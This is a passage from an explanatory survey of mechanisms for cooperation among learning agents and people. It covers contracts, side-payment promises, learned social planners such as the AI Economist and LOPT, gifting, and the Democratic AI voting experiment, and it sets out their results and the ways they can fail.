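In the proof, the proposer also receives the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total welfare is −2 and a refusal leaves each player at −2, so the proposer ends at 0 and the other player stays at −2. The 1.5 rule combined with a fixed payment of 1 to the proposer produces this split. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair. The veto ensures that an agent doesn't lose by taking part, but it doesn't entitle the agent to a share of the group's gain.

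The right to propose is worth 2 in this game, which is the entire gain from cooperation. Tossing a coin for it would give each player −1 on average, but one of them would still get the entire gain. A designer could instead limit contracts to a fine for defection. The proposer could then not add the fixed payment, and both players would end at −1. The same limit can backfire in a less symmetric game, where the best plan might leave one agent worse off than before. That agent would refuse unless it was compensated, which a fine for defection cannot do.

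The split also depends on what the agents expect to happen if the responder refuses the contract. In the stag hunt, if they expect to go back to foraging, the responder would get 1 by refusing, so the proposer takes 3 of the 4 that joint hunting produces. If they expect to hunt together anyway, the responder would get 2 by refusing, and the proposer gains nothing from offering a contract. An agent that can make refusal worse for the others can therefore take more from them without overriding a veto.

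### When several agents can make promises

The theorem allows only one proposer. With two or more, as Christoffersen and colleagues point out, the agents can fail to reach the highest welfare. Economists had already found a similar failure when they examined the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let all players simultaneously make binding promises, before the game, about what they will pay one another for each combination of actions.

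In their leading example, two players each decide whether to contribute to something they both use. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. The table shows the payoffs without promises, then the payoffs when each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. In the last column, the second player keeps that promise, while the first instead promises to pay the second 1.1 for each contribution either player makes.

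| Outcome | No promises | Each pays 2 for the other's contribution | First player switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only the first contributes | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only the second contributes | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The middle set of promises makes it safe for both players to contribute, but the first player gains by switching away from it. After the switch, the first player does best by not contributing, and the second still contributes because doing so earns 0.1 instead of 0. The first player gets 2.9 instead of 2, while total welfare falls from 4 to 3. The second player has the same incentive to switch.

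Jackson and Wilkie measure this temptation by a player's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it were the only one making promises. Here each player's solo payoff is 3, but their combined payoff is never more than 4. No outcome can therefore give both players their solo payoff, and the only equilibria are inefficient ones in which the players choose their promises at random.

A sole proposer in the contract model would do better for the group in the same game. It would get both players to contribute, keep 4 for itself and leave the other with 0. A promise can only give away the promiser's own reward, but a contract can also take reward from the other player, so the proposer has a reason to increase the other player's gains.

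Side promises can sustain cooperation in some social dilemmas. For a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players have identical payoffs and mutual cooperation gives the highest welfare, Jackson and Wilkie's condition compares greed with fear. A player who wants to defect while the other cooperates gains the amount of greed but has to pay the other the amount of fear as compensation for being exploited. In the contribution game, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so the player profits from paying. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, both are 1, so neither player profits. Mutual cooperation can then survive if each player promises to pay 1 if it defects against a cooperator.

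Players can also use promises as threats. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the best outcome, the first driver swerves and gets 1, while the second gets 2. If the second driver swerves instead, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If they crash, each gets −10.

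Before playing, the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. This makes swerving so expensive that the first driver will go straight whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve, and welfare falls from 3 to 2. The first driver never pays the 20, so a log of completed transfers would show nothing unusual.

Jackson and Wilkie found that efficient outcomes are easier to sustain with three or more players. A player can commit to avoiding an action by promising each of the others a large sum if it takes that action. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising to return the money, but in a three-player game, either of the others would have to return both sums after receiving only one. Players can use such commitments to sustain any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium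 of the original game.

However, every original equilibrium remains, including any in which nobody contributes. The other players could also cancel the commitments if they all colluded. Two players can get the same help from an enforcer, a third party with no stake in the game who holds deposits and returns them according to what the players do.

Even successful promises serve only those who make them. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two firms sell the same product and compete on price until neither makes a profit. If each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit whenever it undercuts that rival, both can charge the monopoly price. When the firms compete on quantity, each could secure at least 80% of the monopoly profit if it alone made promises. No split gives both firms that much, so the collusion fails. A contract with one proposer would allow the firms to collude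 in either case. The theorem counts only the agents' own welfare, so pricing agents that maximise it may be overcharging their customers.

### Limits that make promises safer

Geffner and colleagues try to keep the benefits of promises while preventing their abuse. They use a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If they choose differently, each gets −2. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. Both choosing A is the only equilibrium.

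The first player can make B an equilibrium by promising to pay just over 1 if both choose it. The second player would then get about −2, down from 0 before the promise, and could not do better by switching to A alone. Geffner and colleagues show that, in theory, a right to cancel all the promises before play would protect the second player. They consider such a right unrealistic in most settings because it would let one player void another's binding contract.

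The alternative is to make promises in small steps. In each round, a player can add promises worth at most 1 for any outcome, and the next round happens only if everyone agrees. The first player adds 1 in each of six rounds, after which both choose B and get 4 and 3. If either player departs from this path, the other ends the talks and both choose A. The promises added in one round are too small to stop both choosing A from being an equilibrium, so neither player can gain an advantage in a single round.

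Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from a few degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the highest welfare that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. It does not guarantee that the players will reach one. Many divisions qualify and each player prefers a different one, so the paper suggests a default, such as an equal split of the gain. Somebody has to choose that default and the size of the cap. Geffner and colleagues note that a mediator could collect the promises, close the talks and enforce the transfers.

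A similar need arises in Jackson and Wilkie's work, where an agent that has signed a good contract with another may still profit from a new promise that undoes part of it. They suggest contracts that forbid any further contracts between the same parties. Such a ban requires control over which promises count, so the operator of the contract system gets a say in every later deal.

### A perfect enforcer

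Christoffersen and colleagues assume that nobody can break a contract. Jackson and Wilkie also assume that promises bind. They mention reputation, deposits and courts as possible reasons, but model none of them.

The proof relies heavily on this assumption and lets the proposer make the fine as large as it likes. Large fines can make up for weak enforcement only up to a point, because an agent can pay only what it has and a larger payment makes corruption more attractive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an enforcer that catches only one defection in ten could still deter defection if the payment were above 10. But because the transfers sum to zero, the fine goes to the other player, which would gain more than 10 from a false verdict and could offer the enforcer almost all of it as a bribe. With a payment of 1.5, it could offer less than 1.5.

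Larger fines therefore help when the enforcer misses defections, but they make a dishonest enforcer more dangerous. The welfare theorem does not cover the enforcer's own incentives.

### Paying for a clean river in pairs

A contract that covers a whole group needs everyone's agreement, so agents may prefer to deal in pairs. Suppose one of ten agents can clean a river. It would lose 5 by doing so, and the other nine would gain 1 each, so total welfare would rise by 4.

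*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) treats conditional payments as a commitment device and gives the range of payments two agents can agree on. The payer will offer at most the loss it would otherwise suffer, and the receiver will accept once the payment covers what it would gain by behaving differently. In this example, a beneficiary would offer at most 1 and the cleaner needs at least 5, so no pair can reach a deal, even though the group as a whole would gain.

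The beneficiaries therefore have to pool their payments. If all nine shared the cost, each would pay about 0.56 and gain 0.44. But an agent that stays out while the others pay gains the full 1. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary agreement must include the freedom to stay away from the bargaining. In their model of a shared good, people first decide whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs undermine the efficient outcome.

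The river example shows why. Suppose the cleaner wants slightly more than 5, so that five beneficiaries cannot profitably pay for the cleaning but six can. If exactly six take part, each gains about 0.17 and has a reason to stay, because the deal would collapse if it left. The other three gain 1 each without paying. The agents would first have to settle which six should pay, and each would rather be one of the three that don't.

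If they cannot settle this and each joins independently with the same probability, the only such equilibrium with any cleaning has each joining about 30% of the time. At least six then join, enough to clean the river, in only about 2.4% of cases. If taking part lowers an agent's payoff by as little as 0.001, this equilibrium disappears too, and the only one in which all nine behave alike is that nobody joins. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) summarises Dixit and Olson's result that, when agents randomise in this way, an efficient outcome becomes less likely as the number of agents grows.

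In the contract model, every agent has a veto, so a beneficiary gains nothing by staying out. If it refuses, the cleaning stops and it gets 0. If the cleaner proposes the contract, it can charge all nine beneficiaries 1 each and keep 4 after its costs. If a beneficiary proposes, it can collect 1 from each of the other eight and pay the cleaner 5, which also leaves it with 4, counting its own benefit of 1. Either way, everyone else ends with 0.

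This works only if a refusal ends the negotiations. After one beneficiary refuses, the cleaner and the remaining eight could still gain 3 between them by making a new deal. A beneficiary that expects this will refuse to get the cleaning for free, and the others have the same reason to refuse. The agents therefore need someone who can stop them from negotiating again, even when a second deal would benefit everyone who signed it.

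## Simulations with learning agents: planners, gifts and contracts

The theorems about gifts and contracts describe agents that have already worked out their best choices. Agents that learn by reinforcement start with arbitrary behaviour and shift towards behaviour that has recently earned reward, while the other agents do the same. They may never find a good outcome that is possible in theory, or may reach one for reasons the theory doesn't cover. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers trained planners, gift-givers and contract proposers in small simulated worlds to see which produced cooperation.

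### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

Baumann and colleagues' planner excludes its own payments from the total reward it tries to maximise, so paying an agent doesn't affect the planner's score in the current round. A payment helps only by changing what the agents learn, and standard reinforcement learning is poor at detecting such an indirect effect.

The planner therefore predicts the agents' next learning step. Each agent's behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that it adjusts slightly after each round to raise its own reward, including any payments. The planner calculates how changing its payments would alter each agent's adjustment, and how that adjustment would alter total reward. With two agents whose parameters are *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, it maximises *V*(*θ*₁ + Δ*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where *V* is the total reward from the task and Δ marks the next adjustment.

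In the study's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so without a planner both players learn to cooperate less. If the planner pays them more than 1 for cooperating, their next adjustment is toward more cooperation. The planner learns to offer such a payment because each extra act of cooperation adds 2 to the players' total payoff.

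Each player started by cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 rounds with the planner, the probability that both cooperated was 98.7%, compared with 0.004% without it. The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing the occasional defection required smaller total payments than rewarding cooperators. The planner's objective slightly penalised payments, so it stopped rewarding cooperators, and its payments fell towards zero.

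This success depended on how much the planner knew about the agents. In the main experiments, it had access to their parameters and to exact values for their expected rewards. When it had to estimate those values from play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reasons to conceal their inner workings. They suggest inferring the parameters from the agents' actions, but leave this to future work.

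The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation in three games. In Chicken, cooperating means swerving, and in the stag hunt it means hunting.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner can add or remove reward | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner can only redistribute reward | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching off the unrestricted planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

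Restricting the planner to redistribution made little difference in Chicken but did the most harm in the stag hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in the stag hunt is to make joint hunting more attractive and joint foraging less attractive, which redistribution cannot do.

However, redistribution could solve this game in principle. In this version, a player gets 3 if both hunt, 1 if both forage, 0 for hunting alone and 2 for foraging while the other hunts. If the planner took 1.5 from a lone forager and gave it to the lone hunter, hunting would be better whatever the other player did. The ten training runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, about what seven near-complete successes and three failures would produce. The planner probably failed to find such a rule in some runs.

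### Whether a planner can be temporary

The last row of the table suggests that whether a planner's power can be temporary depends on the game. In the stag hunt, cooperation survived without the planner because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. The agents needed help to reach it but had no reason to leave it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed because each player gains by defecting once the threat of punishment is gone.

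Chicken fell in between. Without the planner, one or both players went back to defecting, but total reward dropped only from about 6.0 to 5.7. If one player defects by going straight and the other swerves, they still get 5.5 between them, split 3.5 to 2. Removing the planner therefore mostly affects how the players share the reward.

A planner's low activity is therefore poor evidence that a group can do without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner was paying almost nothing by the end of training, but its power to punish still sustained cooperation. A fixed expiry date would suit a planner that helps agents coordinate. But where agents still have a private reason to defect, somebody has to hold the power permanently, and the group needs some other check on how they use it.

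The planner was much less reliable in a game played over many steps. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) tested it in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a small grid and pick up coins. An agent gains 1 for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can, each averages 0.

In five training runs of 250,000 rounds, the planner raised total reward above this level, but by very different amounts. Some runs ended with only slight cooperation. The rewards could also be unequal, and in one run an agent's reward was far below 0. Baumann isn't sure why, but suggests that the planner may have rewarded or punished the agents for taking coins of any colour, so that one of them took more coins overall. Nobody had told the planner to favour either agent, but its objective did not depend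 on how they shared the total.

### How the objective decides who gains

Suppose a planner can choose between two outcomes for a pair of agents, with rewards of (10, 2) or (5, 5). A planner that maximises the total reward picks (10, 2), because its total is 12 rather than 10. A planner that maximises the product of the rewards picks (5, 5), because its product is 25 rather than 20. Switching the objective from the total to the product lowers the first agent's reward by 5 and raises the second's by 3, even though the agents, the environment and the planner's abilities stay the same.

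Baumann mentions both objectives. The sum is the simplest measure of welfare. The product comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal for how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement. It multiplies the two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The comparison above assumes that both agents would get nothing on their own. If the first agent could get 4 on its own and the second still nothing, the gains would be 6 and 2 in the first outcome and 1 and 5 in the second. The products would then be 12 and 5, and the planner would switch to (10, 2). Whoever estimates what the agents could get on their own can therefore change the result without changing the formula.

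A planner that could move reward freely might choose (10, 2) and then transfer 4 to the second agent, leaving both with 6, which is better for each than (5, 5). But (10, 2) and (6, 6) have the same total, so a planner that maximises total reward gains nothing from the transfer unless it also changes behaviour.

Whoever can edit the objective can also turn the planner against some of the agents. Suppose someone replaced total reward in the look-ahead rule with the first player's reward from the task. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the first player does best by defecting while the second cooperates. The planner would still predict learning steps in the same way, but it would learn to reward or punish the second player until that player cooperated. This takes an incentive of just over 1, well within the limit of 3 that Baumann and colleagues set. The first player would then get 4 from the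 task and the second 0.

The researchers avoided this problem by rewarding their planners for the agents' welfare and giving the planners no income of their own. The planners' success shows that a learned planner can pursue an objective it is given, but not how it would behave if it could profit from its position. Researchers also chose the objective in all of these simulations, although people have voted on the objective in other experiments.

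### What tax planners can see and change

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a planner learns to set income tax rates in a simulated economy. Agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. They differ in skill, so some earn much more per house than others. The agents also learn, each to maximise its own utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with effort.

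The team first had the planner maximise the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same. If two agents hold 10 and 2 coins, equality is one third and the product is 4. If they hold 5 each, equality is 1 and the product is 10, so the planner prefers the second outcome. In a later version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the team also tried an objective that adds up the agents' utilities, with more weight on those who earn less. The team stresses that the designer can choose any objective.

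*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is named after the Pigovian tax, the economist Arthur Pigou's idea of charging people for the harm they do to others. The paper trained a planner to approximate such a tax by maximising total reward. The table compares the three planners.

| | Look-ahead planner | AI Economist | LOPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Total task reward, less a small cost for payments | Equality times productivity, or utility weighted towards low earners | Total reward, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance |
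| What it sees | The agents' actions and, in the main experiments, their parameters | The map, trades, incomes and possessions, but not skill or effort | The whole state and every agent's action |
| What it changes | A payment or punishment for each agent | Seven tax rates, the same for everyone, once per tax year | A tax rate and an allowance rate for each agent at every step |

The AI Economist has the least discretion of the three. The researchers fixed the income brackets, required one schedule for all agents and had the simulator share the revenue equally. These limits guard against favouritism, but less well in a small group. In the four-agent economy, only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket, so the rate for that bracket was in effect a tax on that agent alone. Raising it also hurt the two least skilled agents, because the top earner then bought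 less wood and stone from them.

#### Results under different objectives

The 2021 experiments compared the AI Economist's learned planner with economist Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. With four agents, the learned planner beat the Saez formula by more than 8% on weighted utility and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the improvements were about 2% and 8.6%.

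The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez formula always scored higher than a simplified US federal income tax on weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity. Judging one tax system better than another therefore involves an assumption about who should gain.

The planner's learned tax schedules were also hard to interpret. In the four-agent economy, it set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on either side. Zheng and colleagues say that the environments are too complex to explain such schedules intuitively. They warn that someone could manipulate a future version to "increase inequality and hide this action behind the results of an AI system", and recommend open inspection of the code. An inspector might not be able to tell from the rates alone which objective had produced them, so detecting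 such manipulation would also require seeing the objective and the training data.

The agents found one way to resist the planner, which was for high earners to alternate between high and low income from one tax year to the next. This moved income into lower tax brackets and reduced their total tax. The planner still outperformed the alternatives. But the simulation tested it against little besides tax avoidance, because the agents had no way to bribe the planner, leave the economy or remove the planner from office.

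Zheng and colleagues also tested one learned tax schedule on groups of four paid participants in the United States, who controlled the agents. It did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on welfare weighted towards the poor. The researchers disabled trading because they found no interface that participants could use well enough, and they cut the bracket thresholds to a third because participants earned less than the AI agents. They also fixed the schedule beforehand, so the planner could not learn from the participants or exploit them.

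The frozen schedule came from a set of trained models that had all performed at least as well as the alternatives. Whoever chooses from such a set has a further source of control. If several planners score equally well on the objective but divide the reward differently, that person can favour some agents without changing the objective.

#### Taxes for individual agents

LOPT has much more discretion, since it can tax and subsidise each agent separately at every step. Hua and colleagues tested it in Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door that opens only if enough other agents pull levers, and loses 1 for pulling a lever. The highest possible total is 9 with two agents and one lever to pull, and 8 with three agents and two levers. LOPT reached that total in both versions by taxing the agent that left and subsidising those that pulled levers.

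LOPT was also tested in Cleanup with five agents. In one example episode, two agents harvested apples throughout and paid heavy taxes, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, and two did some of each. LOPT's objective does not include fairness, but the form of the tax gives the cleaner some protection. The tax is a percentage of what an agent has just earned, and cleaning earns nothing, so the planner can pay an agent that is cleaning but cannot tax it. The planner could still push an agent into cleaning by taxing it heavily whenever it harvested.

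Hua and colleagues prove that a planner maximising total reward will approximate the ideal Pigovian tax, but the proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another. That influence is central to a social dilemma, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

#### Larger simulated economies

More recent planners govern far larger groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Mi and colleagues in which a government announces a policy and 1,000 simulated individuals respond, compared with 100 in an earlier benchmark in the same simulator. Each individual responds to the population's overall behaviour instead of tracking every other individual, so the number of interactions to model grows in proportion to the population rather than its square. Other successors, such as the LLM Economist, use language models.

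Mi and colleagues' planner achieved a fourfold gain in output per person over the Saez formula and a nineteenfold gain over the 2022 US federal income tax. No plausible tax reform would multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so these figures probably reflect how the simulated economy responds to tax. Output per person is total output divided by the population, so it ranks (10, 2) above (5, 5) and can't be used to tell which of the 1,000 individuals gained.

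Rawat cautions that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, and that an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. A 2022 simulation described in the survey, with 100 worker-consumers, ten firms and a government that sets taxes, had several very different near-equilibria. A planner's result in a single run may therefore be one of several outcomes that the same rules could produce.

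### Gifts between learning agents

Lupu and Precup found that gifting could greatly improve learning among agents that harvest a shared resource, but they called their analysis of its effects preliminary. Any improvement in their two budget versions reflects both the agents' generosity and a subsidy.

Wang and colleagues tested gifts without a subsidy on agents trained with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. Gifting made the agents more likely to reach the better equilibrium in coordination games such as the stag hunt.

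The stag hunt is also the game in which cooperation survived the removal of Baumann's planner. Where a temporary planner is enough, gifts may be enough too, and they give nobody power that they would later have to give up. But gifts are less dependable, since they work only from some starting points, whereas the planner succeeded from one where the agents would otherwise have learned to forage.

Gifts did badly in harder dilemmas. Christoffersen and colleagues let agents give gifts as large as the payments in their contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup, agents with gifts earned far less total reward than agents with contracts, as did agents that only learned to maximise their own reward. Gifts failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though agents could give them in an extra step after playing, and so could have rewarded cooperation.

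Agents can also learn how much to reward one another for particular actions. LIO, a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues, works this way, and Hua and colleagues compared it with LOPT. In Escape Room, LIO came close to the best total, but its results fluctuated as agents went back to acting selfishly. In two-agent Cleanup, it failed to learn efficient behaviour when Hua and colleagues lifted a restriction on how the agents could turn, and it was still unstable with the restriction in place.

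A simpler scheme for giving reward did well on a 7 × 7 map but poorly on a 10 × 10 map, where apples grew back more slowly. LOPT came close to the best total on both. These results favour the planner, but it saw the whole state, while each agent saw only its surroundings. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of central control from the benefit of seeing more.

### Contracts and a central controller

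Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents to propose, accept and play under contracts in five games. The researchers wrote the form of the contract for each game, and the proposer chose a single number within it, as in the Cleanup contract.

| Game | Dilemma | Number in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Payment for defecting, from 0 to the number of agents |
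| Public goods | Each unit invested returns 1.2, which all agents share equally | Payment per unit not invested, from 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | Payment for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby, from 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | Cleaning the river earns nothing | Reward for each piece of waste removed, from 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | Cars hold up an ambulance | Payment per unit of distance that a car is behind the ambulance when it merges, from 0 to 100 |

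These contract forms already contain much of the solution. The Harvest contract, for example, defines overharvesting, so the agents only have to settle the fine. The forms also affect who gains. None of the five includes the fixed payment with which a proposer can capture the whole gain from cooperation. By leaving it out, the researchers removed the proposer's main means of taking a larger share before training began. In the public goods game, if everybody invests fully, each agent ends with 0.2 whatever the fine is.

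#### How the agents learned to use contracts

Learning to propose contracts is difficult because a contract's value depends on how the other agents respond. Early in training, agents may respond badly to a good contract, and the proposer may then abandon it. The training method MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning) deals with this in two phases. For about nine-tenths of the training, the program imposes random contracts and the agents learn to play under each. It then fixes how they play and trains them only to propose contracts and to accept or refuse them.

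The agents have no veto during the long first phase. In the second phase, the program counts the answers of only two randomly chosen responders at a time, which helps the proposer explore more contracts. With eight agents, seven are responders. If a contract harms one of them and the other six accept it, the program leaves out the harmed agent's objection in five out of seven cases. Each responder still learns when to refuse, because its answer sometimes counts, but the proposer trains against a weaker veto than the one in the theory.

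#### Where contracts won and lost

The researchers compared the results with gifting, with separate training, in which each agent maximises its own reward, and with joint training, in which a single controller chooses every agent's action to maximise total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts reached the best possible total for all three group sizes. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA almost always did at least as well as joint training and often far better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best. The map was large enough for two agents to keep out of each other's way, so there was little conflict for a contract to resolve.

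MOCA performed worse than joint training in the public goods game, especially in the larger groups, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the same contracts did not. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that this game is unusual because the best behaviour is simple (invest everything), while learning how to respond to each contract is hard. In that case, concentrating early on contracts that seem promising works better than trying contracts at random.

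Another reason may be that larger groups need higher fines. An agent that invests 1 gets back its share of 1.2, which is 0.6 in a group of two and 0.15 in a group of eight. To make investing worthwhile, the fine has to exceed 0.4 in the smaller group and 0.85 in the larger one. If the program draws fines evenly between 0 and 1.2, about 67% of them are high enough with two agents but only 29% with eight. Agents in larger groups then spend most of the first phase learning to play under contracts whose fines are too low.

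Joint training is also a weak test of central control. The controller has to learn which combination of actions is best, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with five possible actions each would have 390,625 combinations. A planner avoids this problem because it sets rewards and lets the agents choose their own actions. The comparison included no such planner, so it shows that contracts can outperform a controller that chooses every agent's actions, but not how contracts compare with planners.

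#### Enforcement inside the simulator

In all of these experiments, the simulator carries out every transfer, whether a planner orders it, an agent gives it as a gift or a contract requires it, so no agent can refuse to pay and nobody has to collect the money.

In the public goods game, larger groups need more reliable enforcement. With two agents, a fine at the maximum of 1.2 makes investing worthwhile on average if an enforcer collects just over a third of what is due. With eight agents, the enforcer has to collect more than 71%, because each agent saves 0.85 for every unit it keeps back. Agents trained only under perfect enforcement have also had no chance to learn how to respond to missing payments.

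## Experiments with people: voted rules, rulers and corrupt enforcers

In the simulations with planners, researchers decided what the planner should maximise. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, tried to give the people under a planner more say by training it to win votes. People then played a game under the planner's rule and under a rival rule, and voted on which to keep.

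### A planner trained to win votes

Four players play a ten-round game. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the players. One player, the "head", receives 10 coins a round. The three "tail" players each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group, and these amounts never change.

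The team compared its planner with three simple rules. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player back 1.6 times their contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they gave, so 4 coins out of 4 count as much as 10 out of 10. The table shows what these rules imply in a group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 if the three players with 4 coins contribute everything.

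| Rule | Head gives all 10: head earns | Head gives all 10: each tail earns | Head gives nothing: head earns | Head gives nothing: each tail earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 6.4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10 | 6.4 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the head gains 6 by giving nothing, and tail players are similarly tempted. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma but keeps the inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule is good for the tail players, but the head would do better to stay out. In a first experiment with 756 people, tail players under this rule quickly learned to contribute, while head players' contributions stayed flat.

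Training the planner on live participants would have cost too much, so the team built simulated players, neural networks that imitated how about 4,000 earlier participants had played. Each simulated player voted by comparing its payouts under two rules, relative to its endowment, because this had best predicted how real people voted. A coin paid to a player with an endowment of 4 therefore counted 2.5 times as much towards a vote as a coin paid to the head. This weighting rewarded the planner for favouring poorer players, separately from how many of them there were.

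The planner then learned by trial and error, over millions of simulated games, to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the hand-written alternatives. Both rules rewarded players for the fraction of their endowment they gave, but the learned rule paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The planner's input covered only the current round, so the researchers could plot its whole policy as a surface, which made it much easier to inspect than the AI Economist's tax schedules.

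New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted for one of the two. The table gives the learned rule's share of the vote.

| Rival | All groups tested | Equal endowments | Endowments 10, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 70.7% | 56.8% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 59.9% | 62.1% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 64.5% | 43.5% |
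| Trained human referees | 63.3% | not tested | not tested |

Koster and colleagues pooled the two most unequal conditions and found no significant difference between the learned rule, which received 47.4% of the votes, and the liberal egalitarian rule.

The human referees were 61 former players who had up to an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They divided the fund for new groups whose members had endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. Compared with the planner, they were reluctant to give the head a low payout and rewarded generous tail players too little. They had practised on only a few simulated games, so the result is little evidence of what an experienced human referee could do.

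### What the voters decided and what they did not

The voters chose which of two rules would govern four more rounds, and the researchers chose everything else, including the game, the endowments and the two rules. A tail player who thought everyone should start with the same number of coins couldn't vote for that. Koster and colleagues say that people keep control of such a system partly by choosing which rules compete. Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the label "Democratic AI" and regard the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning.

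The researchers also made each rule's chance of being used equal to its share of the vote. If three of the four players preferred rule A, the group played under A with a probability of 75%. Nobody could gain by voting strategically, and a lone dissenter still had a one in four chance of getting their preferred rule. The planner's objective was similar, since it maximised total votes and a fourth vote was worth as much as a third. A planner that only had to win a majority would have gained nothing from the fourth player's vote once it had the other three.

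Even so, Koster and colleagues worry that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider this less serious in their game, where disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones, and suggest that a designer could add protection for particular groups to the objective.

One of their experiments shows why the majority did not favour a rule that neglected the head player. They trained a second planner on simulated players that maximised their own earnings and voted by the same formula as before. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid mostly the three tail players and neglected the head. When real people played under its rule, head players soon stopped contributing, which hurt the tails too. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the original planner's rule.

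The head player was safe from neglect because the others needed its coins. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the head supplies 62.5% of the fund if everyone contributes fully. If three players had 10 and the fourth had 2, the fourth would supply only 6.25%, and the others would hardly miss it. A vote-seeking planner could then neglect the fourth player and lose little. The software prevented the planner from singling out a player by number, but the planner still had access to the endowments, which would identify the one player whose endowment was different.

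Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to design rules that elected representatives could adopt or refuse. In the experiment, though, the learned rule set every payout in every round, with no elected representative involved. Koster and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept in a simple game.

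### A ruler who moves last

A vote on the rule gives players little protection if somebody can take the fund afterwards. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) studied the power to take the fund by itself, and researchers have since adapted its design for language models. In the experiment, 280 students in 70 groups of four played once, anonymously and for real money. Each student had $10 and could move any part of it to a group fund, which tripled in value before the four shared it equally. A group could earn between $40 and $120. Each dollar contributed returned only 75 cents to its contributor, so a purely selfish player would give nothing.

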